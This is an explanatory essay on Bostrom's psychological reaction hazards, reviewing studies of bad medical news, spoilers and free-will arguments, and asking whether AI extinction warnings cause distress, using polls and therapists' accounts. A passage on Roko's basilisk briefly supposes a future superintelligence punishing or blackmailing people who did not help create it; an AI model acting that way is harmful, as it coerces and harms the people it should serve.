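# Psychological reaction hazards: how true information can harm through the feelings it causes

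## What is a psychological reaction hazard?

A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that true information will lower the well-being of the person who receives it, by causing sadness, disappointment or some other psychological effect. Information that can pose this risk includes a grave medical diagnosis, the final score of a match that someone has recorded to watch later, and warnings that AI may kill everyone, if the warnings are true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the category in *Information Hazards* (2011), as part of a catalogue of the ways knowledge can do harm.

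The idea is much older than the term. Bostrom's 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* opens with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". He cut the line before publication but left the passages on psychological harm unchanged.

### Information hazards in general

Bostrom defines an "information hazard" as a risk that spreading true information, or the chance of its spreading, will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He introduced the term to discuss exceptions to a presumption that he thinks almost everyone shares, that knowledge is good and people should uncover and spread it. Even a creationist who wants evolution out of the schools believes that evolution is false, and so does not object to teaching the truth. Most people also accept some exceptions, such as courts keeping jurors from learning certain things and novelists holding back the ending.

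The information has to be true. If a doctor wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, her misery comes from an error, and Bostrom leaves errors out because many of the ways they hurt people are obvious. The information only has to create a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, stresses in an explainer that something can be an information hazard even if it never causes harm.

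Bostrom classifies these hazards in two ways, one of which is by how the information travels. He lists six modes. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using fission to power a bomb. Sometimes the danger comes from drawing attention to something already public. People also pick up information by copying a model, which he calls a template, and by reading signals about the hidden qualities of whoever is speaking or acting. The sixth mode is evocation, where the risk comes from how somebody words or presents the content. A vivid description of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

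The other sorting goes by effect, and has six classes.

| Class of risk | An example |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | A burglar learns when a family will be away |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Buyers of health insurance learn their genetic risks, and the insurers do not |
| Risks of irrationality and error | A recovering alcoholic reads a loving description of a great wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | A mother learns that her son is dead |
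| Risks from information technology systems | A worm spreads through a network |
| Risks from development | Basic research in physics opens the way to nuclear weapons |

Psychological reaction hazards belong to the fourth class, but most of the later interest has gone to other parts of the table. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, for example, applies Bostrom's definition to biological information that someone could misuse, and Convergence Analysis judges that the concept is most useful for large-scale and technological dangers. Convergence Analysis also corrects people who use "information hazard" only for information that hurts whoever knows it. That narrower group has no settled name, though "knowledge hazards" and "direct information hazards" have been suggested. Applied work occasionally mentions emotional harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey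 of what can go wrong with text-generating AI, lists a patient's distress at learning a diagnosis as one example of an information hazard, alongside leaks of trade secrets and private data.

### Disappointment, spoilers and mindset

Bostrom divides the category into three subtypes. The simplest is the disappointment hazard, in which bad news hurts the person who receives it. His example is a mother on her deathbed whose only son is away fighting in a war. She faces two separate risks. One is that her son will die, which need not have anything to do with information. The other is that, if he dies, she will find out. Suppose he has died and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives quickly, she spends her last days in agony and despair, but if it arrives late, she dies in peace. The example isolates the harm caused by the information, because the son is dead in both cases.

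Most cases are less clear, because the person may learn the bad news anyway. When people are sure to hear of a misfortune eventually, Bostrom describes their disappointment as already "committed" as soon as the misfortune happens, even if nobody feels it for some time. If the mother had been forty and healthy, she would have learned the news when her son failed to come home, so hiding the letter would only have delayed her grief. Silence prevents only the distress that disclosure would have added, so if there were a 90% chance that she would find out some other way, withholding the letter would spare her about a tenth of the grief on average and give her whatever benefit came from the delay.

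Delaying bad news can do a lot of good. Bostrom writes that, for some people, knowing the day and hour of their death long in advance might cast a shadow over their existence. They will die either way, but they would live under that shadow for less time if they learned the date later.

That remark comes from his discussion of spoiler hazards, the risk that early disclosure will destroy fun that depends on ignorance and suspense. His simplest example is hide-and-seek, which would lose its appeal if nobody could hide. He also describes how his father sometimes missed an important televised football match because of work, planned to watch the repeat, and avoided any news that might reveal the result. His grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints that gave too much away.

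Bostrom calls spoilers a special kind of disappointment, but he also lists them as a separate subtype. This makes sense because a spoiler need not be bad news. The father's team may have won. He wanted to know the score and would have learned it that same evening. The grandfather could not have excused himself by saying that the news would have come out anyway, because the only harm was that the father heard it too soon. In the mother's case, by contrast, there would have been much less reason to keep quiet if the news had been certain to come out later.

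Mindset hazards work more slowly. Exposure to certain kinds of information may change a person's basic attitude for the worse. Bostrom suggests that too much knowledge of the dark side of human motives may breed an unwanted cynicism, and he mentions the worry that scientific reductionism strips life of its mystery. He relies mainly on Nietzsche, who warned that life "atrophies and degenerates" when people study and value history to excess.

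Nietzsche's *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (1874; translated by Ian Johnston, revised edition, 2010) defends the need for history as well as warning against its excess. "To be sure, we need history," he writes in the preface. He holds that a person, a people and a culture need the historical and the unhistorical equally. By the unhistorical he means the capacity to forget and to live within a limited horizon. How much history is too much depends on who is taking it in. Some people have so little "plastic force", his term for the power to absorb the past and heal from it, that a single painful experience destroys them, as if they bled to death from a scratch. Others come through terrible events almost unharmed, and the strongest nature he can imagine could absorb the past without limit. He argues that an excess of history does five kinds of harm: it weakens the personality, leads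 an age to imagine itself more just than any other, disrupts a people's instincts and keeps them from maturing, spreads the belief that humanity is old and its living members are latecomers, and brings on a mood of irony that turns into cynicism.

Nietzsche's example has very little to do with feeling bad. The modern man in his essay is a spectator who wanders about enjoying himself, and even great wars hardly affect him. His trouble is that he can no longer act or take anything seriously, and he might report on a questionnaire that he was perfectly content. Bostrom says only that if Nietzsche is right, this is an example of a mindset hazard. But the example stretches the category. If a mindset hazard can reduce someone's well-being while leaving them cheerful, then well-being has to include more than mood, and some of the damage will show in conduct.

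### Where the category stops

Bostrom introduces psychological reaction hazards by contrasting them with the harms he has discussed up to that point, which happen because information changes what somebody does. A burglar's knowledge of a family's holiday dates does not harm them until he breaks in, whereas the letter hurts the mother as she reads it. One piece of news can pose both kinds of hazard, as when a man who learns that his firm is failing loses sleep and also sells his shares in a panic.

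Bostrom puts harms that depend on irrationality or false belief in a separate class. He imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to doing whatever his scripture commands. If Bob learns that the scripture commands him to drink sea water, this true information will hurt him, but only because of his mistaken faith in the book. The mother's grief involves no such mistake, since it is a fitting response to her son's death. The same class includes what Bostrom calls neuropsychological hazards, in which information harms people through quirks in how human brains are built. He cites a 1997 episode of a Japanese cartoon in which a strobe-lit explosion, rather than any bad news, sent 685 children to hospital.

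This border is not perfectly sharp. People who overrate their own abilities are often happier for it, and Bostrom classes the loss of such useful illusions as a "de-biasing hazard", which he lists under irrationality and error. But someone who is sad to learn that he is a mediocre pianist has surely encountered a disappointment hazard too.

The hazard hardest to distinguish from a psychological reaction hazard is the belief-constituted value hazard. On some views of well-being, knowing or not knowing certain things is itself part of a good life, so information can make a life better or worse regardless of what the person feels. Bostrom's examples of knowledge that might be bad in itself include knowledge that ends an innocence someone values for its own sake, and other people's knowledge of things we would rather keep private. The simplest case is a person with a basic preference not to know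 about some subject. On a theory that measures well-being by the satisfaction of preferences, learning about it harms that person by definition, even if it causes no unpleasant feeling.

Whether such hazards exist depends on the theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three standard families of theory. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so information can harm the person who receives it only through her experience, then or later. Desire theorists hold that well-being is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that it is having certain goods, which may include knowledge. The usual test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked without her being able to tell that they were unreal. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and take this to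 mean that something besides experience matters. A hedonist can answer that believing real achievements matter for their own sake may well bring us more pleasure, so the intuition does not prove that they do. The entry treats the dispute as open and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

Bostrom labels embarrassment a mixed case. When an embarrassing fact about someone gets out, she may feel ashamed, which is a psychological reaction. She may also lose ground to rivals who now look better, and if privacy is good in itself, she has lost that too. People will go to some trouble to avoid embarrassment even in their own eyes. Bostrom describes the student who puts off revising until the night before an exam so that a failure will not count against his intelligence.

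Evocation hazards belong to the other classification, by mode of transfer, so they can occur together with any of these. A letter telling the mother that her son has died poses a disappointment hazard. If it also describes his last hour in detail, it poses an evocation hazard too, and she may suffer more from the description than she would have from the bare fact. The distinction matters in practice because a writer who has decided that the mother must know can still choose how much detail to include.

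### Whether ignorance would be better

Information can be a psychological reaction hazard and still be worth sharing. Bostrom counts the letter as a hazard because it would distress the mother, even if learning the truth would be better for her on balance. She may need to change her will, and a habit of concealing unpleasant news may erode trust in a society. One might also think that a life goes worse, other things equal, when the person living it is ignorant of important facts about what she cares for most. If the mother dies in peace believing that her son is alive, she dies in what Bostrom calls a fool's paradise. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good can think that the letter would improve her life even though it would ruin her last week. A hedonist would have to find the benefit in somebody's experience, and there may be little to find when she has so little time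 left. The two could therefore disagree about whether to give her the letter even if they agreed about how much she would suffer.

The father is in an easier position because he chose not to know the result of his football match. He knew there was a result and roughly what he would lose by hearing it early. Nobody asked the mother whether she wanted to know her news, and they could hardly have asked without giving it away.

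This difference matters for the responses that Bostrom lists. The first, and in his view often the best, is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may outweigh its harms by so much that people still gather and share too little of it. People can tolerate some risks or insure against them. If more is needed, they can take steps short of censorship, such as putting less effort into finding or spreading certain kinds of information. A filmgoer who fears spoilers, for example, can stop reading reviews. When the danger comes from incomplete information, it may help to supply the rest. In other cases, it may help to choose the format and context carefully.

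Of these, only avoiding the source is illustrated with a psychological hazard, in the example of the filmgoer. Bostrom recommends fuller information for certain ideological hazards and for markets where one side knows more than the other, and careful presentation for distraction and some kinds of bias. Both extend easily to bad news, though he does not apply them there himself. A frightening diagnosis may be easier to bear with an account of the treatments, and a letter that delivers bad news can be worded carefully. Bostrom is also wary of anyone who wants to restrict information for other people's good. He notes that such policies have often served special interests, and that convenient exceptions to truthfulness can erode the norm itself. He left the policy questions for a companion paper.

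He also did not try to work out how common or serious any of these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. For some other hazards in the catalogue he could cite studies, such as research linking news reports of prominent suicides to copycat deaths. For psychological reaction hazards he offers an invented deathbed scene, a family story and a conditional appeal to Nietzsche. These examples show that the harm is possible, but not how large it is. Psychologists have separately measured the size of the harm from bad news and from spoilers.

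## How much harm do unwelcome truths do?

### Learning that you will fall ill

Genetic testing for Huntington's disease is one of the best-studied sources of bad news. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that slowly damages movement, thinking and behaviour, and eventually kills. Each child of a parent with the faulty gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A test can show healthy adults, with near certainty, whether they will develop the disease. At the time of the studies below, no treatment slowed it, so a bad result had little medical use.

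Most people at risk do not take the test. In *22 years of Predictive Testing*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) estimated that 17.4% of British adults with a 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014. Fear of the result is one likely reason, but Baig and colleagues also mention money worries, difficulty getting to a clinic, and that some people never learn a relative has the disease. Among those who took the test and whose reasons the clinics recorded, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future.

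People who learn that they are at higher risk of Huntington's disease cope better than one might expect. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year after their results. The tests of that period could usually only raise or lower a person's estimated risk, and for some people they did neither. The 58 people whose risk went down were less distressed at every follow-up than before their results. The 37 whose risk went up showed no significant change from their starting levels after a week or a year, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The 40 whose risk stayed the same did worst. Their well-being was below its starting level at each follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed than the people whose risk had gone up.

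Uncertainty seems to have been harder to live with than bad news. But all of these people had asked for the test, so the 40 who learned nothing were also disappointed not to get a result. Someone who has never wanted to know may find uncertainty much easier to live with.

Thirty-seven people are also too few to reveal a rare disaster. In *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, Almqvist and colleagues (1999) surveyed testing centres around the world that had tested 4,527 people in total. Forty-four of those people, just under 1%, had a crisis that they classed as catastrophic: 5 killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 were hospitalised for psychiatric reasons.

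The disease itself probably caused some of these crises. All five people who died already had signs of Huntington's, as did about half of those who attempted suicide. Using English records, Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) found in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased* that people with the disease have about nine times the odds of dying by suicide. But the disease cannot easily explain the 13 people without symptoms who had a crisis in the first year after testing. Eleven of them had received bad news, and only about half would be expected to have done so if the result made no difference. If bad results were as common worldwide as in Britain, about 2,000 people received one, and roughly one in 200 of them had such a crisis. People were at higher risk if they were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history.

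To find out how the same sort of people would have felt without their results, researchers have to decide at random who gets them. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial called REVEAL that did this. The researchers recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and tested them for ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. They gave 111 people their results and showed the other 51 only the usual risks for people of their age and sex with an affected relative.

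Over the following year, the two groups had almost the same anxiety and depression scores. Anxiety averaged 4.5 among those who learned their results and 4.4 among those who did not, on a scale that runs to 63. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7, on a scale that runs to 60. The 53 carriers of ε4 were not significantly more anxious or depressed than the people who had learned nothing, and the data ruled out a difference of five points, which Green and colleagues treated as clinically meaningful. The separate comparison matters because about half of the first group had received good news, and their relief could have hidden distress among the carriers in the group averages.

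Carriers did have more distress about the test itself than people who got good news (8.5 against 4.8, on a scale that runs to 75), and they were more likely to report that learning the result had affected them badly overall. Six weeks after disclosure, Green and colleagues could not rule out a five-point difference in this distress between carriers and people who had not been told their results. Withholding the results upset people too. Some of those who did not get them were openly dissatisfied, and 16% of that group dropped out, compared with 5% of those who did get them.

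A much larger study, *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026), measured distress in 3,414 people who were hoping to join a drug trial. They learned their APOE result and whether a brain scan had found raised levels of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. One to three days later, people with good news on both counts averaged 5.5 on the 75-point distress scale, while those with high amyloid and two copies of ε4, the worst combination, averaged 14.1. People with worse news were clearly more distressed, but no group's average reached a level that would concern a clinician. Individual scores varied so much, though, that some people in the worst-off group must have scored above 20, the threshold Green and colleagues use for possibly significant distress.

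These results are reassuring about people who choose to know. Of the 301 people who took part in REVEAL's first telephone interview, 118 withdrew before giving blood. Green and colleagues excluded anyone who scored high on anxiety or depression, and everyone else attended a 90-minute education session and met a genetic counsellor. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, a 2026 trial of ways to deliver the same result, 598 of the 604 participants chose to learn it. The four-fifths of people at risk of Huntington's who never took the test are a different population. Some of them may have avoided it because they expected to cope badly, and some of those expectations may have been correct.

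The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a 2016 review, covered 14 studies, all American, and 11 of them used REVEAL data. Careful delivery may partly explain the good results. According to *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a 2022 review, the REVEAL team later shortened the counselling without making disclosure less safe. However, they could not show that ε4 carriers told by telephone did as well as those told in person. The dying mother in Bostrom's example would have received a letter she had not asked for, with no preparation.

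### Preferring not to know

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome published on condition that the scientists left out his APOE result and did not tell him what it was. Many people also prefer not to know about their own futures. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports a study of deliberate ignorance, which is choosing not to learn something that one cares about and could find out for free. The study used face-to-face interviews with representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain.

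One of their questions resembled Bostrom's example of knowing the day and hour of one's death. In Germany, 87.7% of people did not want to know today when they would die, and 4.2% did. Nearly 90% did not want to know when their partner would die, and 86.5% said that as newlyweds they would not want to know whether their marriage would end in divorce. Answers in Spain were similar. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know the answers to all ten questions, which included pleasant ones such as what they were getting for Christmas.

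Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these refusals by anticipated regret. In their theory, a person imagines each possible answer and judges how much better or worse off she would be for knowing it, compared with not knowing. She then avoids the choice that could leave her with the greatest regret. Suppose a woman of fifty thinks that learning she will die young would lower her life satisfaction by 50 points, that learning she will live to an average age would change nothing, and that learning she will live to a great age would add 20 points. She does not ask, because asking could leave her with 50 points of regret and not asking with at most 20.

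This rule ignores probability, so the woman would refuse to ask even if she were very unlikely to die young. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero did not measure how people valued each answer, so they tested the theory indirectly. The theory predicts that people who avoid gambles are more likely to avoid knowledge. They were, but only by three or four percentage points on average.

If people do decide in something like this way, their refusals reflect the worst news they can imagine, so a high rate of refusal does not show that the truth would usually hurt them much. People also tend to overestimate how long bad news will hurt. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed this in 1998 with academics waiting to hear whether they would get tenure, a permanent post. The academics expected a refusal to make them less happy for years, but those who had already been refused tenure were about as happy as those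 who had got it. When people picture a misfortune, they tend to forget that the rest of life will go on and underestimate how well they will find consolations and excuses.

This tendency has limits. Some misfortunes do make people unhappy for years, and someone who refuses to learn the date of her death may be right that knowing it would spoil the time she has left. She may also prefer not to know, regardless of how she expects to feel. Still, the number of people who avoid a truth is a poor measure of how much it would harm them.

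### Spoilers

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also asked their interviewees to imagine a situation like that of Bostrom's father, in which they are watching a recording of a World Cup match and a friend who already knows the result walks in. In Germany, 76.9% said they would not want the friend to tell them.

This kind of caution may be unnecessary for short stories. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (Leavitt and Christenfeld, 2011), 819 students read stories by writers such as Anton Chekhov, Agatha Christie and Roald Dahl. Each student read one story unaltered, one preceded by a separate paragraph that gave away the ending, and one with a similar paragraph incorporated as its opening. The students then rated the stories from 1 to 10.

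| Type of story | Unspoiled | Spoiled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 |

The students preferred the spoiled stories in every genre, though only by about half a point. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers who know the ending can follow the plot more easily and see what each development means. They add that people may still fear spoilers because nobody can compare reading a story for the first time with and without knowing the ending.

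This explanation doesn't easily account for one of their results. The spoiler made no difference when it was the opening of the story, even though those readers also knew the ending. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers who find a revelation inside a story may expect further surprises at the end. That is possible, but they did not test it.

Most later experiments have instead found that spoilers reduce enjoyment. Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum (2015) found this using longer spoilers and measuring enjoyment with twelve questions rather than a single rating. William Levine, Michelle Betzer and Kevin Autry (2016) found it with spoilers shorter than Leavitt and Christenfeld's. Susanna Oad (2016) tried several kinds of spoiler and found no significant effect on a single rating of enjoyment, although the longer ones reduced suspense. The effect seems to depend on how much the spoiler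 reveals and what researchers count as enjoyment.

These experiments don't settle how much harm the grandfather did with his hints. Bostrom's father had been looking forward to his match, whereas the readers had neither chosen their stories nor looked forward to them. Much of the pleasure of watching sport also comes from not knowing who will win, while a good story offers plenty to enjoy besides its ending.

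### Arguments against free will

Mindset hazards are the hardest to test, because they develop slowly. The closest experiments come from research on free will. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) gave some students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, and others a passage that did not discuss free will. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that showed each answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had read Crick's argument cheated more. In a second experiment, students who had read statements denying free will paid themselves suspiciously large sums for correct answers. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Two Japanese-Translated Scales* (2021) lists later experiments in which similar texts seemed to make people more aggressive, conformist and prejudiced.

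The cheating result, which would have made mindset hazards easy to demonstrate, did not replicate. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with 621 people, where Vohs and Schooler had used 30, and found no difference in cheating. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will* (2020) describes a similar failure with a different effect. An earlier experiment had suggested that reading Crick's passage changes how much people slow down after making a mistake. This time the passage weakened belief in free will by between 0.20 and 0.33 standard deviations, but it did not change how much people slowed down. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2022) then combined 145 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that such texts slightly weaken belief in free will. After allowing for small samples and unpublished failures, they found little evidence that the texts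 change anything else.

These failures count against the idea that a single unsettling argument makes people behave badly. They are only weak evidence against Nietzsche's claim, which is about years of absorbing history. Reading Crick's passage for a few minutes barely changed what the students believed, so it could hardly have changed their outlook on life. Philosophers still dispute whether free will is an illusion, so the passage may not count as true information.

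Surveys cover more of people's lives, but they are harder to interpret. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties* notes that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to be more satisfied with their lives, though a satisfying life may also encourage the belief. A proper test of Nietzsche's claim would have to follow people through years of study and separate the effect of what they learned from the effect of the temperament that drew them to it.

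On this evidence, disappointment hazards are real, but people who asked for the news and had some preparation usually feel only mild distress. A small number suffer badly. Spoilers have a small effect on how much people enjoy a short story, and researchers disagree about whether they increase or reduce enjoyment. Mindset hazards remain a conjecture, because the experiments have tested only a few minutes of reading, not the whole education that worried Nietzsche.

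## Does believing that AI may kill everyone make people ill or unhappy?

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) dates the latest round of warnings to 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

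### Do the warnings fit the category?

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so whether warnings that AI may kill everyone are psychological reaction hazards depends partly on whether they are right. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argued in October 2026 that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of men so clever that their own inventions endanger the world, and journalists have asked too little about where the warnings come from. If the story is false, someone who lies awake over it is like the healthy woman wrongly diagnosed with cancer, and their misery falls outside the definition.

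A frightening story could be correct wherever it came from, even if an industry promoted it for bad reasons. Ball accepts that the warnings are old, and one of the earlier ones he mentions is *Superintelligence* (2014), by Bostrom himself. He says his real objection is to the framing, not to anyone's probabilities.

It also matters which claim frightens people. "AI will kill everyone" is either true or false, but nobody can check yet. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" is harder to classify, because humanity's survival would not refute it. It can only be judged by whether the evidence supports the number. "Some of the people building AI think it may kill everyone" is true even if Ball is right about everything, because Hubinger has said so under his own name.

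That last claim can frighten people by itself, just as it would be alarming to learn that a bridge's engineers refuse to cross it. Suppose a woman hears about Hubinger's estimate and becomes convinced that she will be dead in ten years. The information was true, but it doesn't support her conclusion. Her own mistake harms her, as with Bob and his scripture. If she correctly concludes only that the danger is greater than she had thought, her fear is as fitting as the dying mother's grief.

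Warnings about AI can pose a psychological reaction hazard whoever is right about AI, but how much of the resulting distress belongs in the category depends on facts about AI rather than psychology. Doom-related distress means anxiety, grief, hopelessness or loss of purpose in people who believe that AI may soon kill or disempower humanity. One can ask how common it is without deciding whether the belief is true.

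### How many people believe it?

Many people say they believe that AI may kill everyone. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity "at some point in the future". 20% answered "very likely", and 53% answered at least "somewhat likely".

Other answers in the same survey make it unlikely that half the country lives in dread. Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, though 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity. The question about destroying humanity gave no date, so some may have been thinking of a catastrophe long after their own deaths. Others may not have thought about it much. Of those surveyed, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have called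 both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile.

After Coxon's resignation, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to SmarterArticles, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. SmarterArticles treats this as a rise in belief caused by the warnings, but the two polls asked different questions. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance is a little over 10% could call that a moderate risk in one poll and "not very likely" in the other without changing their mind.

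Asking people how concerned they are comes closer to measuring feelings. In an older YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and another 27% were somewhat concerned. A follow-up found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. In a separate YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race and 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation. Even people who say they are "very concerned" may mean that governments should take the risk seriously, and may not be distressed by it themselves.

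SmarterArticles argues that the belief does not move people, since they tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity and then go back to using chatbots. Its evidence includes a march in London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which one organiser called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. The march took place six months before Coxon resigned, so it cannot show how people reacted to him. People who do not protest may also still be distressed, since someone who has lost all hope about AI has little reason to march.

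### Anxiety about AI, and about work

People can believe that AI may kill everyone without worrying about it much. Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 10%, while one thinks about it twice a year and the other every night. People can also worry without being ill. To diagnose generalised anxiety disorder, for instance, a clinician looks for excessive worry on most days for at least six months, which the person struggles to control and which causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. If someone tells a pollster that they are "somewhat anxious", we learn almost nothing about whether they meet that standard.

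Surveys show a lot of worry about AI. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports that 53% of 2,201 American adults were very or somewhat anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. By comparison, 62% were anxious about paying bills. The American Psychological Association, a separate body, asked about stress in 2025, and 57% called the rise of AI a significant source of it, up from 49%, according to MediaPost's *Poll*. But the therapy provider Thriveworks, which has an interest in the subject, found that only one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). These estimates range from 25% to 57%, and probably reflect the wording of the questions at least as much as how anxious people are.

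None of these figures separates fear of extinction from other fears about AI, the most common of which seems to be about work. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, from August 2026, lists job replacement as the main concern. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from the year before. A designer who expects to lose her job to AI would tell a pollster that AI makes her anxious, even if she had never heard of Hubinger.

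Beliefs about AI can also cause a loss of meaning. In a May 2026 survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), American adults chose between two statements. 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% preferred the statement that it would free them to find greater purpose. The first group was predicting a world in which humans survive but have too little to do, so their worry would remain even if warnings of extinction stopped.

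The psychiatrists' poll also took place too early, in April 2026, to measure any effect of the September warnings. So did the American Psychological Association's next survey, which questioned 3,132 adults between 29 July and 24 August. Keating (2026), in *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI*, reports that 77% named the cost of living as a significant source of stress and 74% named the future of the nation. She points out that the answers are self-reports, not clinical assessments, and that a single survey cannot show what caused the stress. In the same survey, 72% said that bad news no longer shocked them as much as it used to, which may help to explain the muted response a few weeks later.

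### What therapists see

Therapists can describe distress about AI in more detail than a poll can. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her workday, as reported in Coleman (2026), *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. She said that she had never seen an existential threat like this in her clinical career and that it affected even clients who did not work in technology. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for the dizzying uncertainty about whether the next advance will help or hurt, which is much vaguer than a fear that everyone will die.

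Accounts like these are good evidence that some people are suffering, but not of how many. Suppose ten of a therapist's forty clients bring up AI in the same month. Nobody could estimate a national figure from those ten, because people in therapy are more troubled than average, and in Silicon Valley many of them will have jobs, friends or savings tied to AI. Coleman expects the number of such clients to rise "exponentially", but that forecast needs a starting count, which these accounts don't provide.

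The accounts can't establish a cause either. Anxious people often attach their anxiety to whatever is in the news, and a man who talks about AI in 2026 might have talked about the pandemic in 2020. To find out whether the warnings made him ill, we would need to know how he would have felt without them. Researchers could estimate this for Alzheimer's risk because they chose at random whom to tell, but a therapist with one client has no comparison group.

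She can, however, learn what sort of distress it is, and whether the warnings are true matters here too. One psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety describes an anxious woman who had concluded that nobody knew how to align advanced AI and that she could do nothing about it. Not knowing whether she had one year left or five made her anxiety worse. Her own therapist treated the fear as irrational, which left her more anxious and feeling that even he did not understand her. Correcting her might have helped if she was mistaken about AI, but he would have needed to know enough about the subject to do so. If she was right, she needed the kind of help people get with a grave diagnosis.

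People can also exaggerate reports of distress as they retell them, as seems to have happened with Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 Roko Mijic posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. If so, reading the post would put the reader at risk. Mijic mentioned that the idea had given somebody nightmares, and he later wished that he had never learned the ideas behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's co-founder, thought the argument was wrong, but he deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years, partly to keep other users from obsessing over it. The ban made the argument famous, and later writers dismissed the stories of panicked users as exaggerated. One forum member remarked that people who confidently described the victims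 never seemed to know any. At least one person does appear to have taken the idea very seriously. In 2025 the New York Times quoted the blog of Ziz LaSota, who had come to believe that hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. If Yudkowsky was right about the argument, none of this was a psychological reaction hazard, because the frightening claim was false. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work, but in that case blackmail by a machine would have been a much greater danger than the nightmares.

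### Abandoned plans

Someone can take the warnings calmly and still change how he lives. The psychotherapist who described the anxious woman also describes an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing. He believed that advanced AI would either destroy humanity or bring a utopia in which nobody aged. He concluded that his work was pointless either way, so he quit. He also wondered whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing his teeth. This is close to what Bostrom means by a mindset hazard, and the prospect of utopia contributed as much to the harm as the prospect of destruction.

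His conclusion that flossing is pointless does not follow from the public warnings. If the risk is 10% within ten years, he has a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and even at 30% he would probably survive. Flossing would be pointless only if he were nearly sure that one of the two extremes would arrive soon. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning, told the New York Times in 2025 that the "all-or-nothing" view of AI, utopia or death, was already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

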